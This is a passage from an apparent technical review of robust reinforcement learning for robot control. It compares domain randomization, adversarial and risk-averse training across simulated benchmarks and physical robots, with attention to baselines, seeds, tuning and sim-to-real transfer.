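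It isn't clear that risk aversion explains these results. WCPG's error under changed parameters was 6.9 at α = 1, where CVaR should equal the ordinary mean, and 5.7 at α = 0.1. The formula printed for WCPG subtracts φ(α)/Φ(α) standard deviations from the mean return, where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. At α = 0.1, this gives the mean of the worst 54% of outcomes, not the worst 10%, so the risk aversion is much milder than the label implies. For RAAC, lowering α from 1 to 0.3 reduced the error under changed parameters from 11.3 to 4.7. But RAAC never learned the basic task well, since its error was at least 6.2 even without any disturbance.

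These rankings did not hold on the quadrotor, which had to fly in a circle. Domain randomization learned the task less well than plain PPO and kept a clear advantage only for unusually light drones. The researchers suspect that the randomization ranges were harder to tune for this task. RARL and RAP each beat PPO on the kind of disturbance they had trained against. When mass and motor noise changed together, every method had about the same error except WCPG, which did worse. The cart-pole results are therefore weak evidence about which kinds of robustness will carry over to other disturbances on more complex robots.

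### Disturbance during training or only at test

Glossop and colleagues trained PPO and RAP for a million steps with white noise of various strengths. The policies generally did best when they had trained without noise, even if the test was noisy. Training with heavy noise in the pushes helped slightly when the test was equally noisy, but noise in the observations reduced the score almost to zero. Training PPO for up to two million steps with noisy pushes didn't solve the problem.

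This doesn't necessarily contradict the success of domain randomization, because white noise changes at every step, while a randomized pole length stays fixed for the whole episode.

Robust-Gymnasium, the suite from Gu and colleagues, lets users choose whether a disturbance occurs at every step or only occasionally. The disturbance can affect the observed state, the observed reward, the action or the environment. It can be random noise, an opponent's choice, or a change to the robot's body or surroundings. The original paper describes over sixty tasks, including walking, manipulation by robot arms and hands, and cooperation between several agents. The documentation now lists at least 170.

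Gu and colleagues mainly use an "in-training" protocol, where the disturbance is present in both training and testing, and a "post-training" protocol, where it is present only in testing. They applied both to PPO on HalfCheetah with noise in the observations or actions. Performance fell quickly as the noise increased, especially when the policy had not trained with it.

The post-training protocol measures transfer, because the policy meets a disturbance it never trained on. The in-training protocol measures how well an algorithm can learn a task that includes the disturbance. A low score under the in-training protocol may mean that the algorithm learned badly, or that the sensors were too noisy for any policy to do well. This protocol can also make an ordinary algorithm robust, since plain PPO trained with a new mass or friction value in each episode is doing domain randomization.

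Some disturbances make sense in only one protocol. For example, corrupting rewards only at test can't change a finished policy's behaviour, because the policy doesn't use rewards to choose its actions. In their "post-training" experiment on rewards, Gu and colleagues reversed the usual order by training PPO with noisy rewards and testing it without the noise.

Neither protocol directly tests whether robustness to one disturbance carries over to another. A direct test requires training on one disturbance and testing on another, as Glossop and colleagues did when they tested RARL on changed parameters. Robust-Gymnasium would allow such an experiment, since users can combine disturbances freely and choose when each one applies.

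Gu and colleagues' tests of robust methods don't rank domain randomization, adversarial training and risk-averse training either. The four methods were:

- OMPO (occupancy-matching policy optimization), for learning while the dynamics change
- RSC (robust state-confounded SAC), which rewrites past experience so that the policy relies less on misleading correlations
- ATLA, which trains against an opponent that distorts observations
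- DBC (deep bisimulation for control), which learns a representation that leaves out irrelevant details

Of the four methods, only ATLA belongs to one of the three families, and its opponent does not change the dynamics. OMPO was also tested on different tasks from the other three. It controlled Ant under varying gravity and wind, and a hopper whose torso and foot changed length, and did much worse than without those changes. The other three were tested on opening a door whose distance and handle height varied together, and on lifting an object whose position and colour varied together. RSC was the most robust of these three, as one would expect on tasks built around correlations. All these tests used the in-training protocol, so they don't measure transfer to unfamiliar dynamics.

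### Attacks on observations

Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) present *RoAd-RL*, a suite that disturbs only observations. They trained DQN, PPO and SAC in simulation to land a spacecraft and to drive on a highway, then tested the finished policies with 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence. The attacks use the policy's gradients to find small changes to its observations that mislead it. The defences filter the observations before the policy receives them, for example by averaging the last three.

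A score of 1 means that the policy did as well as it would with no attack or defence. Against the strongest attack on the SAC lander, averaging raised the score from 0.59 to 0.75. On the highway, two defences did more harm than the same attack. SAC scored about 1.00 under attack with no defence, 0.53 with averaging and 0.17 with a filter meant to detect attacks.

These results show that a defence should also be tested without an attack. But like ATLA's tests, they can't show which policy will cope with a heavier lander or a slippery road, because the physics never changes. An attack on observations gives the policy false readings of a familiar system, whereas a change in dynamics can leave the readings accurate but alter the effect of the policy's actions. Filtering the readings can't correct for that change and may make the policy perform worse. For example, averaging the last three observations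 delays the policy's information by about one step, which could matter if the changed robot falls faster than the original.

RoAd-RL also can't compare training methods yet, since all its defences act after training. Mohan and colleagues plan to add adversarial training later.

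## How much of a gain belongs to the robust method?

A robust method may beat an ordinary learner because it copes better with changed dynamics, or because it trained for longer, started from a better base learner or had better settings. In the main comparison in RobustRLlib, the library and benchmark from Chen and colleagues, robust methods score about 8 points more than ordinary learners on a normalized scale, where 0 is usually a random policy and 100 a very good one. Comparing each method with its own base learner reduces the gain to about 4 points, and extra training, memory and different settings may explain part of the remaining gain.

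### Fourteen robust methods and six ordinary learners

Six of the 14 robust methods are online, meaning they learn by running a simulator: DR-SAC (domain randomization built on SAC), RARL built on PPO, RARL built on TRPO, ATLA, ATLA-SA (ATLA with memory and a smoothness penalty) and RSC-SAC. The other eight are offline and learn from a fixed set of recorded data. Some also train for the worst case, but none can run new episodes under changed dynamics.

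The grid has 220 test configurations, 110 for online methods and 110 for offline ones, so no method is tested on all of them. Each configuration changes one factor, such as gravity, friction, the robot's body or the strength of its motors. Only eight interfere with the policy's actions instead of changing the dynamics, so the grid is almost entirely a test of changed dynamics.

Chen and colleagues sorted the configurations into four levels of shift. For the hopper, HalfCheetah and the walker, the levels change gravity, the body or motor strength by 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in either direction. The levels are less regular in other tasks. For a robot arm that reaches for a target, motor strength is 40%, 20% and 10% of the default at the first three levels and twice the default at the fourth.

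The robust group leads the ordinary one by 10.3 points at the mildest shift and by 5.1 at the strongest, and both groups' scores fall as the shifts grow. If the lead came purely from robustness to changed dynamics, one might expect it to widen with larger shifts. But strong shifts can shrink the lead, because a policy that falls over at once scores close to zero however it was trained. The robust policies may also simply be better controllers, even with no shift. The published comparison by level covers only the four shifted levels, so it can't separate these explanations.

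### Gain over the base learner and gain over the pool

Chen and colleagues measure gains in two ways. The gain over the base learner is a method's score minus the score of the ordinary algorithm it builds on, such as DR-SAC minus SAC. The gain over the pool is the average score of a group of methods minus the average of all six ordinary learners. The brackets below hold 95% intervals:

| Group | Methods | Gain over base learner | Gain over pool |
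|---|---|---|---|
| Online, altered environment | DR-SAC, RARL-PPO, RARL-TRPO | **6.6** [3.8, 9.6] | 9.6 [7.3, 11.8] |
| Online, altered learner | ATLA, ATLA-SA, RSC-SAC | 5.5 [2.8, 8.3] | 9.5 [7.2, 11.8] |
| Offline, altered learner | RFQI, RORL, ATLA-IQL | 3.8 [0.8, 6.4] | 2.9 [1.3, 4.4] |
| Offline, altered data | RAMBO, RSC-IQL | −0.1 [−2.7, 2.1] | 7.6 [4.2, 11.1] |
| Offline, generative model | ROMB, FWM, PLR-PVL | 2.5 [−0.3, 4.9] | **9.8** [7.9, 11.7] |

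The generative group has the largest gain over the pool, but most of that gain comes from IQL (implicit Q-learning), the ordinary offline learner that all three of its methods build on. The methods beat IQL by only 2.5 points, so IQL itself must be about 7.3 points above the pool.

The pool is an even odder baseline for online methods, because it combines two online learners, SAC and PPO, with four offline ones, which learned from recorded data and took a different set of tests. For the group that alters the learner, the same subtraction puts the base learners 4.0 points above the pool, which leaves 5.5 of the 9.5 points for the robust methods. The subtraction doesn't work for the group that alters the environment, because only two of its three methods count towards the gain over the base learner. The third is presumably RARL-TRPO, since plain TRPO is not among the six ordinary learners.

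Weighting each group by its number of methods, the average gain over the pool is about 7.9 points for all 14 methods, and the average gain over the base learner is about 4.1 points for the ten methods whose base learner is in the comparison.

The 6.6-point gain is hard to use for choosing between domain randomization and adversarial training because it averages the gains of one method from each family. Both methods might gain 6.6 points, or one might gain about 13 and the other nothing. Chen and colleagues plot every method's scores in the appendix but do not tabulate separate gains for DR-SAC and RARL.

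The intervals come from resampling each method's five training seeds 10,000 times, so they show how much the gains might change with different seeds, but not with other tasks, settings or methods. Even with only seed variation included, they are wide enough that the 1.1-point difference between the two online groups is very weak evidence that the groups differ.

ATLA, ATLA-SA and RSC-SAC train only under the nominal dynamics. Nearly all the tests change the dynamics, yet these methods gain almost as much as methods that disturb the simulator. Either protection against other disturbances also helps when the dynamics change, or much of the gain comes from something else that these methods have and their base learners lack.

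A percentage gain also depends on how well the baseline scored. Vinitsky and colleagues built all their methods on PPO, which makes their gains easier to interpret. On the holdout tests, domain randomization improved on PPO by 246% for the hopper and 24% for Ant, but the hopper's gain in raw return was less than twice Ant's. The percentages differ so much mainly because plain PPO scored much lower on the hopper than on Ant.

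### Training ranges

DR-SAC was trained on a narrow range of dynamics. For the three locomotion robots, Chen and colleagues varied gravity, the body and motor strength by up to 10% either way, so the mildest tests are at the edge of the training range and the others are outside it. In the maze, DR-SAC trained with up to 7.5 newtons of added friction, but the friction tests start at 10. This setup is much less favourable to domain randomization than RRLS, where the training and test ranges were identical.

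On the other hand, DR-SAC trained with variations in gravity, the robot's body and motor strength, which are exactly what the locomotion tests change. The RAMU experiments showed how much a designer can gain by knowing which parameter to vary. RARL, in contrast, trained against an opponent that pushed the robot's feet or torso with up to 5 newtons. DR-SAC's result therefore reflects good information about what would change but a poor estimate of how much. A wider training range might have improved its scores under strong shifts, although Hamed and colleagues' results suggest that this is far from certain.

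### Training time, memory and base learners

Chen and colleagues trained the methods built on SAC for 1 million steps and those built on PPO or TRPO for 2 million, except for ATLA and ATLA-SA, which they trained for about 5 million. The difference between SAC and PPO is defensible. PPO needs more steps because it discards old experience, but each step takes less time. On the walker, 2 million steps of PPO took 0.8 hours and 1 million steps of SAC took 1.6 hours.

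ATLA's longer training compared with PPO is harder to defend. Chen and colleagues kept the difference to match the budgets in the original ATLA experiments, but this also reproduces the confound. Training plain PPO for 5 million steps would show how much of ATLA's gain comes from longer training. The result is hard to predict, because extra training made some policies in the AD-RRL experiments worse under changed physics.

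ATLA-SA also has the smoothness penalty and, in most tasks, a memory of the last 100 steps, both of which plain PPO lacks. Zhang and colleagues, who developed ATLA, tested these ingredients separately. Below are the average returns under the strongest attack on observations:

| Method | Hopper | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 636 | 1,086 | −872 |
| PPO with memory | 784 | 1,259 | −513 |
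| PPO with smoothness penalty | 1,076 | 2,908 | 2,511 |
| ATLA | 976 | 2,213 | 33 |
| ATLA with memory | 1,224 | 3,219 | 716 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | **1,772** | **3,239** | **3,765** |

On Ant, the smoothness penalty alone did much better than the opponent and memory together, with less than half the training steps. On the walker, adding the penalty to ATLA with memory made almost no difference. The opponent clearly contributes something, but how much depends on the robot. These results come from attacks on observations, so each part's share of the gain could be different under changed dynamics. RobustRLlib's ordinary learners include neither PPO with memory nor PPO with the penalty, so its main comparison cannot show how much of ATLA-SA's gain comes from the opponent, the memory or the penalty.

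The base learner also affects direct comparisons between the families. In the main grid, domain randomization appears only with SAC, and the online adversarial methods only with PPO or TRPO. Chen and colleagues found that learners like SAC, which reuse old experience, generally did better on locomotion, while learners like PPO did better in the maze and the car-racing task. If DR-SAC beats RARL-PPO on the hopper, the advantage may therefore come from SAC rather than from domain randomization.

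Subtracting the base learner's score only partly solves this problem, because the robust version may use different settings. On the arm-reaching task, plain SAC had a learning rate of 0.0003 and a discount factor of 0.99, while DR-SAC had 0.001 and 0.95. ATLA-SA's policy had a learning rate of 0.001 on most tasks, compared with 0.0003 for PPO. The robust methods may well need these settings, but their gain over the base learner then includes the effect of the settings as well as that of robust training. To separate the two effects, experimenters could also run the base learner with the robust method's settings.

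### Results by type of disturbance

Chen and colleagues tested both online and offline methods on the hopper under 22 disturbances. The disturbances included noise and attacks on observations, interference with actions, changed dynamics and delays. The dynamics tests weakened the motors by 20% (either throughout the episode or gradually), cycled motor strength up and down, pushed the torso with 60 newtons, or added noise to the robot's motion.

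Among the online methods, DR-SAC did best under changed dynamics and delayed actions, and ATLA-SA did best under disturbed observations and actions. Each method led on one disturbance it had trained for and one it had not. DR-SAC's training on the hopper included no delays, so its success with delayed actions may be another example of training on varied dynamics giving robustness to other disturbances. SAC may also cope well with short delays on its own, since the longest action delay tested was one control step of 8 milliseconds.

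This pattern is a reasonable starting point for an engineer who knows what kind of disturbance to expect. But Chen and colleagues warn that the ranking depends on the task and the specific disturbances, and these results come from one robot.

They also combined disturbances, but only for ATLA-SA and RORL, the methods they considered strongest online and offline. They tested the hopper with changed friction, mass and motor strength, pushes of 119 newtons, noisy motor commands, and delays of one or two steps. Delays alone lowered the score by about two thirds, and changed dynamics lowered it even more. With everything combined, both methods scored less than half of what they scored under nominal conditions. The experiment didn't include domain randomization or RARL, so it can't show which family handles combined shifts best, but it does show that a policy that wins a test with one disturbance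 may perform poorly on a real machine.

### SPiDR's penalty for disagreement

High reward is not enough if a robot also has to avoid damaging itself. To keep a policy within a cost limit after transfer, As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, combine domain randomization with a penalty for uncertainty. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw simulator parameters and run the policy, as in ordinary domain randomization.
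2. At each step, also calculate the next state under several other draws of the parameters, starting from the same state and action.
3. Measure how much these next states disagree, by adding up the variances of their coordinates.
4. Add λ times this sum to the step's cost.
5. Train the policy to maximize reward while keeping the average penalized cost within the limit.

The cost used in training is therefore

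c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + λ × v(s, a),

where c is the ordinary cost and v is the total variance. If a robot stands still and all the simulators predict nearly the same next state, the penalty is almost zero. If it leans so far that it recovers in some simulators and falls in others, the penalty is large. The policy learns to avoid such states even when the average cost there looks acceptable.

This pessimism makes SPiDR resemble risk-averse training, but SPiDR does not optimize CVaR. It maximizes an ordinary average of reward over the simulators, and its variance term penalizes disagreement about good outcomes as well as bad ones, as in Pan and colleagues' work on a racing car.

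The real cost is provably at most the simulated cost plus a term that depends on the gap between simulation and reality. If the penalty is at least as large as that term, a policy that meets the limit in training will also meet it on the real system. But λ is hard to choose, because nobody can measure the gap without data from the real system, and disagreement between simulators can't reveal an effect that all of them leave out. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that the real dynamics are close to those in the simulators.

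In simulation, As and colleagues tested SPiDR on six tasks with changed dynamics, and it met the cost limit on all of them. Domain randomization with a cost limit but no penalty failed on all six, as did training on the nominal dynamics. RAMU did about as well as SPiDR on the tasks from the Real-World RL suite. On a race-car task, where the training simulator left out tyre forces and detailed motor behaviour, only SPiDR met the limit. SPiDR can therefore sometimes cope with missing mechanisms, even though its penalty doesn't measure them directly.

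Two simpler remedies did not work on the race car. In simulation, widening the range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make domain randomization safe. On a real remote-controlled car, setting a stricter cost limit during training reduced the cost but did not keep it within the original limit. With a training limit of zero, training did not find a policy that met the limit even in simulation. This is some evidence that a stricter cost limit is not enough to make domain randomization safe, at least for this car.

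The comparison with RAMU on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, is less fair. SPiDR completed every trial, while RAMU followed the commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest. As and colleagues ran RAMU with its default settings and a single simulator, but trained SPiDR on varied simulators. For SPiDR, they also recommend starting with a large λ and reducing it on the real robot until the cost is close to the limit, so SPiDR had a setting adjusted on the target system. They suggest that RAMU might transfer better if combined with domain randomization.

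### A humanoid and a drawer

Chen and colleagues compared plain PPO, DR-PPO, ATLA-PPO, RAMU-PPO and SPiDR-PPO on two simulated tasks: walking with a Unitree G1 humanoid and opening a drawer with a Franka robot arm. This comparison is fairer than the main grid because all the methods use PPO as their base learner and get the same number of training interactions in each task, about 147 million for the humanoid and 157 million for the drawer.

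The methods still had different information. PPO and RAMU-PPO trained on the nominal dynamics, while DR-PPO, ATLA-PPO and SPiDR-PPO trained with randomization. ATLA-PPO therefore combines domain randomization with an opponent that disturbs observations, so its results don't isolate the effect of adversarial training. The equal budget also treats ATLA-PPO differently than the main grid does. Half of its interactions train the opponent, so its policy learns from half as many as DR-PPO's.

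In the drawer task, success meant opening the drawer by more than 30 centimetres. The researchers tested 14 conditions outside the training ranges, such as slippery handles, a heavier cabinet and longer delays. DR-PPO and SPiDR-PPO both had a success rate of 99.6%, but 84% of SPiDR-PPO's episodes stayed within the limit on joint-limit costs, compared with none of DR-PPO's.

SPiDR-PPO is clearly the better of the two for an engineer who cares about wear on the joints. But the result doesn't show that domain randomization is unsafe in itself, because DR-PPO trained without a cost limit, so nothing discouraged it from bending a joint too far. The comparison lacks DR-PPO with a cost limit and no uncertainty penalty, the version of domain randomization that As and colleagues used. Testing that version would show how much of the 84% comes from the limit and how much from SPiDR's penalty.

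On the humanoid, Chen and colleagues measured return in five conditions outside the training ranges, and separately measured how often the robot stayed upright for 20 seconds with delays of 20 to 80 milliseconds. The two policies with the highest returns survived only about a quarter of the episodes with delays. SPiDR-PPO did well on both measures, and under delays it had the best return and the best survival.

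This result is hard to credit to the penalty because DR-PPO may have trained without delays. The general list of training ranges for the humanoid includes delays of 20 to 60 milliseconds, but the separate settings for DR-PPO include only noisy observations and pushes. If only SPiDR-PPO trained with delays, that alone could explain much of the difference in survival.

### Seeds and intervals

The humanoid and drawer results come from three seeds per method, which can leave them quite uncertain. *CRAX* (2026), a fast benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained every method with 20 seeds on eight tasks. The 95% interval extended about 90% of the mean score to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Further seeds narrowed it less. On two tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 did, because the first few runs happened to agree.

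Variation between training runs probably doesn't explain a difference of 84 percentage points, but it could usually explain a difference of five or ten points between two methods with three seeds. Testing each policy for more episodes doesn't help much, because 128 episodes per condition already measure a given policy precisely, and more wouldn't show what another training run would produce.

The type of interval matters too. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calculated several kinds of 95% interval from the same ten runs of DQN. Four of them did not contain the mean of 250 runs. The interval from a method that makes few assumptions about the scores did contain it, but that method gives very wide intervals even with many runs.

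*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends calculating an interval for the difference between two methods when their separate intervals overlap. Suppose one method scores 60 ± 4 and another 66 ± 4, from independent runs. The intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference, 6 ± 5.7, excludes zero. Chen and colleagues give such intervals for the gains they report.

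The 2021 paper also favours the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores. It varies less than the median when there are few runs, and one extreme run can't distort it. But designers of robust methods want to know about failed runs, which the interquartile mean can hide. If a quarter of training runs produce a policy that falls over, it leaves out all of them. It is a good summary of typical performance, but a comparison of robust methods should also report the bad runs.

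Most advice of this kind assumes that the test resembles the training conditions. Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, propose introducing a shift during the test and analysing performance as a time series. They argue that experimenters can estimate how much of a drop the shift caused because they control the simulator. This would help interpret the robust group's 10.3-point lead at the mildest level, since a policy that is simply a better controller would be ahead before the shift as well as after it.

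### Tuning without sight of the test

Running more seeds does not make a comparison fair if one method has better settings than the other. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), performance varied more with the choice of settings than with the choice of seed. On continuous-control tasks, the kind used for most simulated robots, algorithm rankings kept changing as tuning increased, even after the best scores had begun to level off. Determining which algorithm is better therefore takes more tuning than finding a good policy.

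A single setting unrelated to safety can change how safe-learning methods rank. PPO's clipping parameter limits the size of its updates. In *CRAX*, reducing it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of three safe-learning methods on one task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, putting them ahead of a fourth method that had previously beaten them.

Tuning can also create an apparent gain where none exists. Suppose a robust method has ten possible settings that are all equally good, and that noise gives each measured score a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of the ten scores will on average be 7.7 points too high. If the ordinary learner tries only two settings, its best score will on average be 2.8 points too high. The robust method then appears to lead by almost 5 points, which is about as large as the gains over the base learner in RobustRLlib.

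Testing the chosen setting again with new seeds removes this bias. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) recommends using separate seeds for tuning and testing. On Acrobot, the best settings performed more than four times worse on the test seeds than on the seeds used to choose them.

Tests of transfer should separate dynamics in the same way as seeds. An experimenter could train on one range of masses and friction, choose the settings on a second set of dynamics, and report results on a third. Vinitsky and colleagues came close to doing this, but their holdout tests reused friction values from validation, and they had trained the domain randomization policies on the validation range. A stricter test would also change something that was not varied in training or validation, such as motor delay.

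The choice of tuning tasks can also matter. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) requires the same settings to work across several tasks. It simulated 10,000 experiments that chose settings on two of six tasks and then tested on all six. Their conclusions varied considerably, especially with only three seeds for tuning, but less with three tasks and 100 seeds.

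Requiring shared settings makes it harder to tailor a method to each test, but it may also hold some methods back. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (2024) found that the best settings can differ greatly between video games, and concluded that no single choice will perform well on all of them. Shared settings may especially hurt adversarial methods, because the right strength for an opponent depends on how easily the robot falls over. A benchmark could reasonably allow separate settings for each robot, as long as every method gets the same number of tuning attempts and nobody uses the test dynamics to choose the settings.

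An engineer who has some recordings from the real machine can also use them to choose settings. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) uses recorded steps to build a model of the target system, then picks the settings that work best in that model. The method is for agents that keep learning after deployment, but the same idea could help to choose an opponent's strength or a randomization range before transfer. It would work best for conditions that resemble the recordings, so a model built from a robot walking on dry floors would be little help in choosing settings for ice.

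## Do simulated rankings hold on physical robots?

Simulated rankings hold only partly on physical robots. In most physical trials, as in simulation, policies trained on varied or disturbed dynamics outperform those trained on one set of dynamics. The order among these robust methods is much less stable. On a real pendulum, an adversarial method that had done well on simulated grids failed every trial. On a humanoid, another adversarial method beat domain randomization by a much larger margin than in simulated tests with random disturbances.

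The main suites can't show whether their rankings hold on physical robots, because they train and test policies in a simulator, which may leave out effects that matter on a real robot. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the poor transfer of their cart-pole policies partly to a worn plastic gear. Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, describe a four-legged robot that sometimes kicked its feet backward because they touched the ground later than the policy was timed for. Varying mass and friction in training may not prepare a policy for either problem.

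### Active domain randomization on two robot arms

Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, argue that uniform sampling spends too much training on easy dynamics. Their method, which is unrelated to OpenAI's automatic domain randomization despite the shared initials, learns which dynamics to sample:

1. Several small networks, the samplers, each propose a setting of the simulator parameters.
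2. The policy runs in each proposed setting and in the default one.
3. Another network, the discriminator, looks at the resulting movements and estimates whether each run came from the default simulator or a randomized one.
4. A sampler earns more reward when the discriminator easily recognizes its run as randomized.
5. The policy trains on the randomized runs for the ordinary task reward, and the samplers and discriminator learn from the same runs.

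The idea is that a policy probably has trouble in settings where it moves differently than it does in the default setting. Once it has learned to handle a setting, its runs there look like its default runs, and the samplers shift to other settings. An extra term in the samplers' update pushes them apart so that they don't all pick the same setting.

This method resembles adversarial training, except that its samplers aren't rewarded for lowering the policy's return. Both methods can produce tasks that are impossible to solve. In a simulated lunar landing task, the researchers first let engine strength range from 6 to 20. The samplers concentrated on engines too weak for a safe landing, and the policy learned badly until the researchers raised the lower limit to 8.

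The physical tests used a robot arm that had to touch a goal (ErgoReacher) or push a puck to a target (ErgoPusher). Mehta and colleagues trained five policies per method in simulation and tested each on 25 random goals, for 125 trials per method in each condition. The conditions differed in motor torque for the reaching task and in puck friction for the pushing task. Active randomization did about as well as uniform randomization or better, and its results varied less. This agrees with their simulations, where it did better on difficult dynamics outside the training range. However, each method's 125 trials come from only five training runs, so they are weaker evidence than 125 independently trained policies would provide.

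### Four methods on a real pendulum

In the bachelor's thesis *Benchmarking Sim-2-Real Algorithms on Real-World Platforms*, Menzenbach (2019) found the opposite order on a Furuta pendulum, a motor-driven horizontal arm with a pendulum hanging from its end. The policy has to swing the pendulum up and balance it.

Menzenbach compared plain PPO and three methods built on it: uniform randomization, active randomization and ARPL (adversarially robust policy learning). ARPL uses the policy's own gradients, rather than an opponent network, to find small changes to the observations, the state or the simulator parameters that make the motor commands larger, on the theory that large commands cause instability.

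In simulation, Menzenbach varied two parameters at a time over a grid and averaged 100 runs at each point, treating an average return of about 450 as a success. The table counts the grid points that reached 450:

| Method | Motor resistance and gravity (36 points) | Arm and pendulum length (25 points) | Arm and pendulum mass (25 points) | Success on the real pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform DR | 32 | 14 | 4 | **100%** |
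| Active DR | **36** | **19** | 3 | 83% |
| ARPL | 35 | 14 | **5** | 0% |
| PPO | 11 | 12 | 2 | 0% |

ARPL's policy takes the simulator parameters as input. Their true values are unknown on a real machine, so the table shows the version that always received the default values. This version did about as well as the two kinds of randomization on the grids, but on the real pendulum it applied very high voltages and failed at the start of every trial.

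Menzenbach also measured a stricter success rate, which requires the pendulum to be almost upright and almost still throughout the last second. ARPL's success rate by this measure fell to zero in simulation too, apparently once the parameters changed. This warning was not visible in the average return. Menzenbach suggests that ARPL may need more tuning, so its failure here is weak evidence against adversarial training in general.

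The difference between the two kinds of randomization may not mean much either. The thesis doesn't give the number of physical trials, but a success rate of 83.33% would fit five successes out of six, in which case the two methods differ by one failure.

Menzenbach also tested only the best policies from each method, whereas Mehta and colleagues tested all five. Uniform randomization did not always produce a good policy in Menzenbach's training runs, and it gave more variable results on the two arms. Picking the best policy hides that weakness, which may explain why uniform randomization did best on the pendulum but not on the arms. This variation should matter less to an engineer who can test several policies on the robot and keep the best than to one who can train only once.

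The thesis also covers a ball balancer, a plate that tilts to keep a ball at its centre, but only in simulation. Active randomization did best on that task.

### Average return against CVaR

Muratore and colleagues compared plain PPO, EPOpt (which trains for CVaR) and their own method, SPOTA, on a real ball balancer and a real cart-pole. SPOTA uses domain randomization and aims for good average performance.

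SPOTA addresses a bias in training on a limited number of simulators. Let Ĵₙ(π) be a policy's average score over n randomly drawn simulators. Then

E[ max over π: Ĵₙ(π) ] ≥ max over π: E[ J(π, ξ) ].

The best score on a sample is therefore too high on average, because the winning policy partly exploits the simulators in that sample. To estimate this effect, SPOTA trains a candidate policy, then trains several reference policies that start from the candidate, each on a new set of simulators. If the reference policies do much better than the candidate on these new sets, the candidate has probably overfitted. SPOTA then starts again with more simulators, and stops once there is enough statistical confidence that the difference is small. This check assumes that the training distribution covers the real system, which nobody can guarantee.

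The researchers ran 40 trials per policy on the ball balancer, five from each of eight starting positions, and ten per policy on the cart-pole. Plain PPO solved both tasks in simulation but failed in all but two of its trials on the ball balancer and in every trial on the cart-pole. SPOTA and EPOpt usually transferred successfully.

In simulation, EPOpt had somewhat lower returns under default conditions but did better under difficult ones, such as low friction. Muratore and colleagues show the physical returns only in a plot, without numerical values, so it is hard to tell whether this trade-off helped on the real robots. The trials support training on varied dynamics, but they don't show whether it is better to maximize average return or CVaR.

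### Adversarial training on legged robots

Queeney and colleagues tested GRAM, their policy with a robust mode for unfamiliar dynamics, on a Unitree Go2 four-legged robot. They compared it with ordinary adversarial training, in which an opponent pushes the robot, and with a teacher–student method. In the latter, a teacher policy receives the true simulator parameters, and a student policy learns to infer the same information from the robot's recent movements. All three methods trained on flat ground with the same random variations in friction, mass, motor strength and joint-angle errors.

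The robot had to walk six metres, with five trials per method in each of seven conditions, or 105 trials in total. In the four easier conditions (default, a frozen hip joint, and 5-degree slopes up and down), every method always reached the goal. GRAM took 8.2 seconds on average, adversarial training 8.7 and the teacher–student method 9.4. The other three conditions separated the methods much more clearly:

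| Condition | GRAM | Adversarial | Teacher–student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 kg payload | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Slippery surface | 5/5 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| Ramp onto foam | 5/5 | 4/5 | 0/5 |

The adversarial policy failed when its wide, cautious gait got the robot stuck, but it still did far better than the teacher–student policy, which had trained with at most 3 kg of extra mass. When Queeney and colleagues widened the training range to 9 kg in simulation, the order with a 9 kg payload reversed. The teacher–student method did best, and adversarial training was too cautious. Adversarial training's advantage on the real robot may therefore apply mainly when designers underestimate the conditions the robot will face. Queeney and colleagues tested plain domain randomization only in simulation, where it scored about the same as the teacher–student method.

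*Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compares domain randomization with adversarial training on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. The opponent can disturb the policy's observations, its actions and the motors, within the same limits as the random disturbances in domain randomization. Training penalizes the opponent for each step on which it attacks, so it learns to concentrate its attacks on vulnerable moments, such as the first step onto a staircase. In simulation, policies trained against attacks at every step could do worse than policies trained with domain randomization when there were no disturbances.

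Each policy attempted each terrain 20 times:

| Terrain | DR | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | **90%** |
| Stairs | 45% | **85%** |
| Gravel | 70% | **90%** |
| Sand | 70% | **90%** |
| Grass | 80% | **95%** |

Over all 100 trials, the success rates were 64% and 90%. The robot also had to imitate a 48-second dance. It lost its balance after 26 seconds with domain randomization but finished with adversarial training.

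This is the strongest physical evidence for adversarial training over domain randomization. But adversarial training started from an already trained policy, so the winning policy may have had more training. Training the other policy with random disturbances for equally long would show how much of the gain comes from the opponent.

Adversarial training had a higher success rate than domain randomization both in simulation and on the real robot, but neither simulated test matched the size of the real difference. In simulation, the success rates were 97% for adversarial training and 94% for domain randomization under random disturbances, and 96% and 0% under attack by a trained opponent. The difference on the real robot was 26 percentage points, between the simulated differences of 3 and 96 points.

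### Policies that transferred without randomization

Xie and colleagues trained a Laikago four-legged robot to trot and pace entirely under default dynamics, and both gaits worked on the real robot. They then measured how much each gait could withstand. The simulated figures are averages over three policies, but the researchers tested only one policy per gait on the robot because they feared damaging it:

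| Limit | Trot, simulated | Trot, real | Pace, simulated | Pace, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra mass | 9 kg | 10 kg | 20 kg | 8 kg |
| Lowest workable motor gain | 27 | 27 | 23 | 30 |
| Delay | 17 ms | 16 ms | 17 ms | 16 ms |
| Uphill slope | 11° | 4° | 13° | 4° |
| Downhill slope | 6° | 6° | 11° | 6° |

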